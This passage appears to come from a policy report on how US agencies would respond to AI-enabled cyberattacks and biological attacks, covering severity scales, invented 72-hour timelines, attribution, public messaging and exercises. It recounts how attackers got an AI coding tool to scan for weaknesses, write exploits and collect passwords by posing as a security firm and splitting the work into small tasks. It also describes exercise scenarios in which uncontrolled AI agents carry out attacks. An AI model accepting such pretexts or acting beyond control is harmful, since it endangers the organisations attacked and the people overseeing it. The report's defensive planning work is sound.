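| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect | A "significant" incident; agencies may form a coordination group |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant effect | As level 3, with more senior officials |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential services on a wide scale, stable government or American lives | As level 4, with the most urgency and resources |

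The line between a "demonstrable" and a "significant" effect is a matter of judgement. The scale also runs opposite to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) scale for disasters, on which level 1 is the worst. An official who hears "level one" on a joint call about a flooded power station could easily misunderstand it.

AI-run attacks can also spread while officials are still discussing how to rate them. An intruder who has entered forty utilities and damaged none may look like a level 2 problem. Officials should base the rating on the damage the intruder could now do, because by the time damage is visible they will have lost their best chance to prevent it.

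### The unfinished update

CISA published a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. It had aimed to finish the update by the end of 2024, according to an earlier notice, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Matthews still describes the update as a draft in late 2026, and the 2016 plan is still the only final version.

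CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) would be an improvement because it names who makes each decision. Under the draft, the agencies in the White House-led Cyber Response Group agree on an incident's severity level. If they can't agree, the National Security Council decides. If ordinary funds are likely to run short, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident, which opens an emergency fund for up to 120 days at a time. After a major response, the group's chair has 30 days to report on how it went.

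Setting a severity level by consensus is slow, so a default would help. If the agencies haven't agreed within two hours, the highest rating any of them has proposed would apply until the National Security Council lowers it. Britain's arrangement is more direct. According to its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), ministers lead through COBR in a national cyber emergency while the NCSC coordinates the technical work.

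Vacancies are a more immediate problem than the wording of the draft. The Homeland Security secretary is supposed to consult the National Cyber Director before opening the emergency fund, but *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that Cairncross is leaving after clashes with other officials over AI security. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's acting director is nearing the legal time limit on his role, with no sign of a nominee. The agency is also rebuilding after staff cuts and has given itself a year to review its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If an attack came in early 2027, the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA could therefore both be new or temporary.

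Industry is also dissatisfied with US planning for a major cyber crisis. A new coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, has made changing that planning its biggest goal (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

### The biological response plan

The National Response Framework is the federal government's general guide to responding to disasters, and its Biological Incident Annex covers outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The health department leads the medical response, and the FBI leads the investigation if the outbreak may be deliberate. FEMA coordinates other federal help, such as transport and supplies, usually after the president declares an emergency or a disaster. The agriculture department leads if the disease affects animals or crops.

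States and counties do most of the hands-on work of responding to an attack. A national network of laboratories lets a state test for the best-known biological weapons agents without sending every sample to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The FBI and the CDC train detectives and epidemiologists to interview patients together, because both need to know where the patient has been.

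Unlike the cyber scale, the annex has no single severity score, so planners have to base decisions on observations, such as the same rare infection appearing in two cities among people who have never met.

### What AI adds to the work

Five tasks belong in both plans.

- *Preserve the records.* Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can require a provider to keep what it has for 90 days, and can renew the request once, while they seek a warrant. They should do this as soon as they suspect that a hosted model was involved, because providers routinely delete old conversations.
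- *Find linked accounts.* An attacker who has one account often has several, and a search for them may turn up accomplices as well.
- *Tighten the model.* The provider can ban an account, block a type of request for everyone, or suspend the model. It should normally take these steps in that order, because hospitals and security teams may be using the same model to deal with the attack.
- *Ask rival companies to check.* A banned user can open an account elsewhere within minutes, so the private matching of account details between companies has to work at night and at weekends.
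- *Use AI in defence.* A model can search millions of log entries for traces of an intruder or help a laboratory compare genetic sequences. People should check its conclusions before anyone shuts down a plant or accuses a suspect.

Rosen and Covino propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which the major model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt AI agents that carry out attacks. ODNI would set it up with industry. The exchange would be well suited to the fourth task, at least for cyberattacks.

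The official playbooks need to define an AI incident before a response can start. CNAS wants CISA's playbooks to distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger essential services. This would help a duty officer, because the owner of an attacked AI system needs help, whereas if someone has used AI to attack a hospital, the hospital needs help and the AI company has evidence.

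### If the attacker used an open-weight model

If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, four of the five tasks become largely impossible. No provider has conversations to preserve or an account to link or ban. Nobody can add a filter to the attacker's copy or switch it off, and rival companies have nothing to compare.

Responders can still look for records elsewhere. If the attacker rented computers to run the model, the cloud company knows who paid, and if police seize his own computer, it may contain his conversations. DNA suppliers and network operators have their usual records. Responders also gain one advantage because they can download the same model and test what help it would have given. The results may suggest which systems the attacker will try next or which treatment will fail. Only a few cleared specialists should run these tests for biology, since the answers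 could be dangerous.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known real response to an AI-run attack was Anthropic's response to a spying campaign in 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and investigated for ten days. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

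People chose the targets and built a system that fed Claude the work in small pieces. They claimed that Claude was helping a legitimate security firm test its clients' defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

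During the ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved. The company publicly disclosed the activity on 13 November, about two months after first noticing it.

Outsiders had good reasons to question the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others complained that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses. The group had relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which made a fully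 automatic attack harder. The company sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits when people take AI attacks seriously.

The 80–90% figure is therefore uncertain, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it. Whatever the true figure was, the bans and notifications are worth learning from. The missing traces matter more for future responses, because a victim that Anthropic hadn't noticed would have needed them to search its own records for signs of the attack. A company can give such details to CISA, which can pass them on to likely targets without publishing them.

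Ten days may be a reasonable time to investigate spies who want to stay hidden, but it would be far too long if the same tools were shutting down water plants. A provider therefore needs to be able to cut off an attacker first and map the rest of the operation later.

### The first 72 hours of an attack on water systems

In this invented case, someone uses an AI agent to attack the control systems of small water utilities.

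| Hours | What people know | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Pumps stop at one plant, and hand tests contradict the readings on the screens | The plant's shift supervisor | Disconnect the control network and run the plant by hand |
| 1–3 | Two nearby towns report the same fault | Each utility's manager, with the state drinking-water regulator | Tell residents not to drink the water; call CISA and the FBI |
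| 3–8 | CISA traces all three faults to one software flaw | CISA on the alert; the cyber agencies on severity | Alert every utility with the same equipment; rate the incident level 3 |
| 8–12 | A plant in another state stops | Any two of the regular cyber agencies | Form a coordination group with EPA, and bring in FEMA because towns need water |
| 12–24 | The attacker's rented server has been sending requests to a hosted AI model | The FBI on the records; the AI company on the account | Preserve the records, ban the account, block similar requests and ask rivals to check |
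| 24–48 | The attack pauses, then resumes more clumsily, probably with an open-weight model | Utilities and CISA on repairs; governors on the National Guard | Repair the most exposed plants first; bring in water by tanker |
| 48–72 | Most plants are safe, but two need new equipment | The president on disaster aid; the Homeland Security secretary on the cyber fund | Approve or refuse the money; set a condition for ending the response |

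The alert in the third row matters more than any later decision. If the agent breaks into two plants an hour and the alert stops it, sending the alert at hour 3 instead of hour 8 saves ten plants. CISA should therefore send a short warning as soon as it sees the pattern and rate the severity afterwards.

A utility might not call that quickly. Once the final rules under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA apply, operators of essential services will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, so a utility that used the full time would report as this timeline ended. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) describes the administration's effort to fit those rules into existing requirements. Consistent forms are useful, but water and power utilities should telephone immediately and send the full report later.

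The FBI may ask the AI company to leave the attacker's account open so that agents can watch it. If the attacker is using the account to help cut off drinking water, the company should refuse. It can copy the records and close the account within minutes.

Outside specialists also need access to the affected systems. After hackers entered a federal agency through an unpatched flaw, CISA found that the agency's response plan was outdated and that unclear procedures delayed outside help, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*. A small water company can avoid this delay by signing a contract with specialists and setting up emergency logins for them in advance.

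Running a plant by hand is the best protection because it works whichever AI model the attacker has. It requires staff who remember how to do it and manual valves that still work. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on discussions with nearly 70 people from industry and government, argues for making this kind of resilience a central aim of American AI security policy.

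### The first 72 hours of an unexplained outbreak

In the second hypothetical case, the response begins when a doctor raises the alarm, which may be a week or more after the patients caught the disease.

| Hours | What people know | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | One hospital has four patients with severe pneumonia, and ordinary tests find no cause | The hospital's infection specialist | Isolate the patients, protect staff and call the county health department |
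| 6–18 | Two more cases appear across town | The county health officer | Interview patients, trace contacts and send samples to the state laboratory |
| 18–30 | The laboratory rules out the usual causes | The state epidemiologist | Call the CDC, alert other hospitals and quietly inform the FBI |
| 30–42 | Sequencing finds a virus with unusual changes | The CDC on the science; the FBI on a criminal investigation | Treat the outbreak as possibly deliberate without announcing that it is |
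| 42–54 | Police have no suspect | The FBI, with the companies' lawyers | Ask DNA suppliers and AI companies to search for related orders and accounts |
| 54–66 | Cases appear in a second state | The health secretary; each governor | Declare a public-health emergency, send medicines and decide on local restrictions |
| 66–72 | An AI company finds a banned account with matching questions | The FBI on the suspect; the health department on treatment | Pass the medically useful details to doctors at once |

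The AI company's records could help doctors treat victims as well as help investigators. If the user asked how to make a virus resist a particular drug, doctors need to know that the drug may fail. The FBI will want to keep the conversation secret, but it can send a two-line medical summary without revealing the suspect or the company. The plan should require the FBI to send this summary within an hour, because existing practice would not ensure it.

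Most unusual clusters of illness are natural, so nearly all of these steps have to make sense even when there is no attacker. But health officials can also mistake an attack for a natural outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Investigators at first blamed food handlers, and the crime came to light about a year later. Calling the FBI early does little harm if agents stay in the background, but police at a hospital door may discourage frightened patients from coming in.

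Delay makes a contagious disease much harder to contain. If cases double every three days, a 12-day delay allows four doublings, so 50 cases become 800. If each patient has ten close contacts, health workers have to find 8,000 people instead of 500.

Suppose the 12 days consist of five before a doctor reports the cases, four in the laboratory and three while officials argue about whether to act. If officials acted immediately, the final number would halve, from 800 to 400. Saving three days in the laboratory would have the same effect but would probably cost far more. These figures apply only to the early stage of a contagious outbreak. Poisoning cases don't keep doubling, although delay can still kill people who need an antidote within hours.

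### Attribution

Responders need to know what is causing the harm, who did it, and whether AI made a difference, but they can act before they know all three. A doctor needs to know only the cause, and a utility repairing its pumps needs to know little more. Prosecutors must meet a high standard of proof about who carried out the attack, and a president considering retaliation against a foreign state has an even greater need to know who did it.

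Evidence from an AI account can implicate the wrong person, such as the victim of a stolen login or a novelist doing research. Investigators should check whether the account holder knew something only a participant could know, such as the date of an unannounced break-in.

Investigating a biological attack can take years. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took until 2010 to close the case. It concluded that an army scientist, by then dead, had sent the letters. A scientific review a year later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Records of an attacker's AI use, if they exist, might shorten such an investigation, but a government shouldn't count on a quick answer.

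CNAS warns that it may be unclear whether a cyber or biological incident was AI-driven, so officials could miss an early warning of worse attacks. It proposes an AI Security Review Board modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which published a blunt report on Microsoft's security failures in 2024 but completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The new board would be full-time and could order companies to hand over information, whereas the old one relied on part-time members and voluntary cooperation.

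### Telling the public

The 2016 directive generally leaves it to the victim to inform the public and other companies, unless the government has a significant interest in speaking. This is reasonable when the attack is the theft of a customer list, but it is a poor rule when a water company hesitates to warn the public for fear of lawsuits. In that case, state or local health officials should give the warning themselves.

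In their first public message, officials should tell people what to do, such as using bottled water, and when to expect the next update. They shouldn't guess at the culprit or mention AI unless that changes the advice, and they should withhold the model's name and the method until providers have blocked it.

A wave of failures in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to tell an attack from an accident. Matthews lists a day-long Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, disrupted banking services and a breach of JPMorgan Chase customer data. US officials said they had no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, called that week a mix of attacks and outages, and warned that criminals pretending to be from a bank could exploit the confusion. In early December, Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*,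 cited three recent cyber incidents and one outage to two House subcommittees as examples of the current problems.

Early in an incident, the most accurate statement an official can make is often that the government doesn't yet know whether it was deliberate. If later evidence proves an early statement wrong, the same official should correct it through the same channel. AI-made videos of false evacuation orders are cheap to produce, so people also need to know in advance which website or radio station carries real orders.

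### State and local responders

Local and state officials and on-site staff make every decision in the first three hours of the water attack and the first 18 hours of the outbreak. But under the 2016 plan, a state or local government joins the federal cyber group only if it owns or operates infrastructure that the incident may affect. Otherwise it receives regular updates. If an attack cut off water from a private utility, the state's governor could therefore be outside the group that sets priorities for restoring it.

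CISA's draft says that no single approach to coordination suits every state, since some rely on an intelligence centre and others on an emergency operations centre. This is true, but leaves each state to work out the arrangements alone. Livesay (2025) reports in *New York, Washington call for clarifying role of states in national incident* that officials from New York and Washington State asked CISA to clarify the states' role. Each affected state should have one seat in the group and one person authorised to speak for it.

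Federal agencies should begin every warning with the information that county health officers and water managers can use, such as which symptoms to look for or which equipment to disconnect. They should write that information so that nobody needs a security clearance to read it.

### The reserve corps and the assessment council

Few agencies employ people who understand both frontier AI models and a field such as water systems or virology. Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government has vetted and cleared in advance. In a crisis they would become special government employees, a temporary status that lets them keep their ordinary jobs. If an AI incident crossed a defined level of severity, some of them would form the Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) to assess the danger and the plans for responding.

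The main advantage of the corps is speed, because its members would already have security clearances. A new clearance can take months, which is too long in a 72-hour emergency. The corps would also cost little between crises.

Many of the best experts work for the companies involved and would have a conflict of interest. Suppose the corps has 100 members and 40 can start within a day. If 15 of those work for the AI company under investigation or a direct rival, 25 remain, and perhaps five of them know anything about water systems. The corps should therefore recruit by subject and include plenty of people from universities, national laboratories and utilities. Company employees could still explain how their own model works, but they shouldn't judge whether to suspend it or a competitor's.

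REACT could also become another meeting that delays action, so it should give a first opinion within six hours and have no power to hold up a repair, a warning or a treatment. Its trigger also needs work. Level 3 on the cyber scale would work for cyberattacks, but there is no equivalent scale for biological attacks, so the health secretary should be able to call the council on suspicion alone. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum already creates a reserve of outside AI experts, so the government should build one list of experts for both the reserve and REACT.

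### Resilience as deterrence

A good response might also prevent attacks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at the Belfer Center argue that new combinations of AI and biology challenge traditional ideas of deterrence, and propose "deterrence by resilience". An attacker has less reason to release a disease if he expects doctors to spot it early, treat it quickly and help trace it back to him. Their programme therefore combines continuous biological monitoring, better attribution, faster response and stronger supply chains. They use the monitoring failures during COVID-19 to identify what to fix.

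The argument that defences deter attackers is strongest for states and organised groups with political aims. A government that wants to cripple a rival won't gain much from a disease that the rival contains in two weeks, and the disease may spread to its own people. The argument is much weaker for a lone attacker who would consider twenty deaths a success, or who doesn't follow public-health news. Deterrence works only if attackers know about the defences, so a government has to publicise some of its monitoring and exercises while keeping the gaps in its defences secret.

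Investing in resilience can be worthwhile even if it deters nobody. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack is 1% and the loss would be $100 billion, which makes the expected loss $1 billion a year. If better detection and medicines halved the damage, the expected loss would fall to $500 million. If they also deterred a quarter of attackers, it would fall to $375 million (0.75% of $50 billion). In this example, 80% of the benefit comes from limiting the damage and 20% from deterrence. The same detection and medicines would also help against natural outbreaks, which are far more common than attacks.

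## Testing whether the plan works

In the invented water attack, CISA can send its alert at hour 3 only because managers in three small towns know whom to call. A real manager might find that the number had changed, or that nobody answered at weekends. A government can find such faults at little expense before an attack, but only by trying the plan out. The FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) points out that a completed assessment can't show whether today's defences and response procedures will work together.

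### Five kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Officials talk through an invented crisis | Disputes over who decides, missing legal powers | Whether the phones, logins and filters work |
| Live drill | Staff carry out part of the plan, such as restoring hospital records from a backup | Real times, missing equipment | How staff behave when they aren't expecting it |
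| Covert test | A tester sends a false report or order without warning the staff | Everyday performance | Anything too dangerous to fake |
| Audit | An outsider compares records with the plan | Expired clearances, flaws nobody repaired | How people decide under pressure |
| Review after an incident | Investigators reconstruct a real event | How the plan coped with a real attacker | Weaknesses that this attacker didn't touch |

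A tabletop exercise is a sensible first step, because an unannounced test of a reporting desk is useless until the desk has staff. *Train as you fight* (2026) argues that agencies then need realistic, military-style exercises to find their blind spots.

People can mistake a realistic test for a real emergency. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a missile warning, which officials took 38 minutes to correct. Every test message therefore needs a code that the recipient's supervisor can check, and a few senior people must know about a covert test so that police don't launch a raid to catch a fictional suspect. With those precautions, the government could test its own reporting desks the way GAO tested the four AI platforms.

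### Cyber exercises

CISA ran the first federal exercise on an AI attack in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA kept the scenario secret, as organisers usually do, so outsiders can't judge how hard it was. A second exercise followed that September. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the aim was to find out what companies and agencies could share and how they should work together in an AI security incident.

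CISA used the lessons from these exercises to write a playbook on collaborating over AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. The playbook relies on voluntary information sharing, and CISA has since shrunk and has no seat on the White House AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) think the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

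Another CISA exercise in 2024, Cyber Storm IX, simulated an attack that mainly hit food and agriculture. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) found that organisations still had trouble linking their technical response to their business response. An engineer may want to disconnect a warehouse's computers while a manager is trying to keep food moving, and a plan written by either one alone won't resolve that conflict. CISA drew its findings partly from the exercise's design stage, which is sensible because difficulty working out whom to invite already reveals a fault.

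The RAND Corporation has held far more AI exercises than any agency has disclosed. By October 2025 it had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these sessions, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack that nobody could attribute. After about a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The scenario is about loss of control, but its first half could just as easily describe misuse.

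Smith and colleagues use two-hour sessions, which need no preparation, to explore problems that nobody understands well yet. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. They also said the United States had no detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. Because the sessions explore poorly understood problems, they are good for identifying missing plans but can't show whether an existing plan works.

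*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Restricting the model meant hurting a company the state had publicly funded. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, and the ministers lost most of the leverage they had been debating.

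Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They had no independent way to test the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also had no baseline assessment of which essential services were most exposed, so they couldn't decide whom to help first. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. Three sessions are a small sample, but the first two problems also appeared in Washington during a real crisis in June 2026.

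Finance ministries and central banks seem to be the best at making each exercise build on earlier ones. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) simulated a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once and used the simulation to test improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops. Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that in October 2026 the G7's finance ministers approved tabletop drills on frontier AI.

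American legislators have also had some practice. In July, members of the House weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on US infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). That may help them write better laws, but they wouldn't be the ones handling the emergency response to a real attack.

### Biological exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as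 the most urgent need. That ranking is only their opinion, though it is consistent with how fast an outbreak grows when it doubles every few days.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference based their February 2025 exercise on a deliberate attack. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group poses as a biotechnology start-up, buys synthetic DNA and uses biological design tools to engineer a virus. The 14 participants included the chief executive of a DNA supplier, the head of a German military laboratory and a Tsinghua University researcher. They concluded that existing security arrangements couldn't cope with AI-enabled biological threats, and that governments needed an official international forum to discuss them.

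The scenario opens with 54,712 cases. Four weeks later there are 363,333, so cases have been doubling about every ten days. The story then jumps a year, to 857 million cases and 60 million deaths, and the participants discuss how to prevent the next attack. This skips the months in which governments would have had to ration ventilators and decide whether to close borders. The jump was reasonable for a discussion of safeguards on AI tools, but a health ministry testing its response would need to play through the missing year.

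It is hard to trace a specific change in any government's plans to the RAND or Munich exercises. Even a government's own exercise may change little. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. The draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge. COVID-19 arrived a few months later, and much of the same confusion recurred.

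Companies are also preparing, mostly for their own problems. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI executives have been planning for the aftermath of a disaster. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that large banks have been working out how to protect accounts and keep operating, and that the extent of federal planning is unclear. A bank and an AI company could each rehearse successfully and still not know how to reach each other outside working hours. CNAS recommends regular exercises that bring government, companies and non-profits together, which would at least expose that problem.

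### The arithmetic of handovers

Suppose an AI company's investigator finds a user who seems to be preparing a biological attack. The warning goes from the investigator to the FBI desk, then to the bureau's weapons specialists, the CDC, the state epidemiologist, and finally the hospitals. If each of these five handovers has a 95% chance of happening on time, and the chances are independent, all five succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Nearly one warning in four is late, even though each office can accurately report that it passes on 95% of warnings on time.

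For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each handover would have to work 99% of the time. Removing steps is easier. If the FBI desk called the CDC itself and the CDC alerted hospitals and the state together, the chain would have three handovers and an 86% chance of success.

One very unreliable handover does more damage than several slightly unreliable ones. If four handovers each work 95% of the time and the fifth depends on an official who can be reached only 60% of the time, the whole chain works 49% of the time. Adding a deputy who can also be reached 60% of the time raises the fifth handover to 84% and the chain to 68%, assuming the deputy's absences are unrelated to the official's. If both are away for Thanksgiving, the deputy doesn't help in an emergency that day.

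One successful drill proves little, because a chain that works 77% of the time will pass even three full drills in a row almost half the time (46%). Testing the links separately is easier and more informative, because a night-time phone call takes ten minutes and can happen every month. The 60% link would fail about five of twelve monthly calls.

### Measures a reviewer can check

| Measure | How to check it | How it can mislead |
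|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to the right official | Send coded test reports and compare the times | An average can hide one disastrous delay |
| Share of contacts reached out of hours | Ring every number at 3 a.m. on a holiday | Somebody answers but has no authority to act |
| Time to patch or restrict | Inspect a sample of hospitals after an alert; have a company restrict a test copy of a model | The maker has issued a fix that few hospitals have installed |
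| Staff with clearance | Compare the duty roster with the clearance records | Plenty of people have clearance, but none is on the night shift |
| Recommendations closed | Repeat the part of the exercise that failed | An agency counts a new memo as a repair |

Suppose five test reports reach the right official after 10, 15, 20 and 25 minutes and 30 hours. The median is 20 minutes, which looks excellent despite the 30-hour delay, and the mean is a little over six hours, which isn't close to any of the five times. The reviewer should find out why the fifth report took so long, including whether it arrived on a weekend.

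The last measure, the share of recommendations fixed, is the easiest to manipulate. If an exercise produced 20 recommendations and the agency says it has closed 18, a reviewer from outside the agency, such as GAO, should retest all 18. If only nine of the fixes work, the rate is 45%, not 90%. The government can publish the percentages while withholding the details of weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed.

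Agencies and private operators also need to judge exercises by the same criteria, as FedScoop's commentary urges. Otherwise, a utility might count a warning as delivered when the email is sent, while CISA counts it only when somebody has read it.

### Signs of a plan that exists only on paper

A reviewer can often tell within an afternoon that a plan exists only on paper. The signs include a job title where there should be a name, a named person with no deputy, and an undated contact list. The plan may also mention a secure line for classified warnings that nobody on duty remembers using, with a password known only to someone who is on leave. The lead American agencies have so many vacancies that some of the posts a plan relies on may be empty.

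Triggers that have never been used are harder to interpret, because the danger may not have reached the agreed level. A reviewer can ask for the dates on which somebody checked the indicator and the written decisions that followed. If there are no such records, the agency probably isn't monitoring the indicator. Officials could also check which triggers would have been set off by the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic's five biological cases and the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI suspended. If these cases would have set off no triggers, the levels are too high or the indicators are wrong.

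Another bad sign is an exercise that ends just before a hard decision, with participants agreeing that the situation is serious and promising to coordinate closely. A better exercise would give the person playing the Commerce Secretary twenty minutes to decide, on evidence that might be wrong, whether to sign an order withdrawing a model that hundreds of hospitals are using. The organisers should then tell the group what harm resulted from the decision. Senior people may dislike this, especially in front of colleagues, so the organisers could keep individual choices confidential and report only where the process failed.

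### Why a quiet year proves little

Officials cannot conclude from a year without an attack that prevention is working. Nobody may have tried, somebody may have tried and failed through incompetence, or an attacker may still be preparing.

When attacks are rare, a year without one is likely whether or not the plan works. Suppose the risk of an attack is 1% a year without prevention and 0.5% if prevention works, and a reviewer starts out thinking the two are equally likely. After one year without an attack, the reviewer should be 50.1% confident that prevention works. After ten such years, that rises to 51.3%, and after fifty, to about 56%. A single attack would change the reviewer's confidence more, lowering it from 50% to 33%, but would still leave the reviewer uncertain.

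Counts of foiled attempts are better evidence, but they are also ambiguous. If DNA suppliers refuse twice as many suspicious orders as last year, screening may have improved, or more people may be trying. Sending suppliers test orders at a steady rate helps distinguish these explanations. If they catch 90% of the test orders in both years but refuse twice as many real orders, the number of suspicious orders has probably risen.

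Years without an attack also make it harder to keep funding and staff. A budget office may cut the people who answer the phones, with no visible effect for some time. Fifty coded test reports a year would give that office fifty results to review even if no attack occurs.
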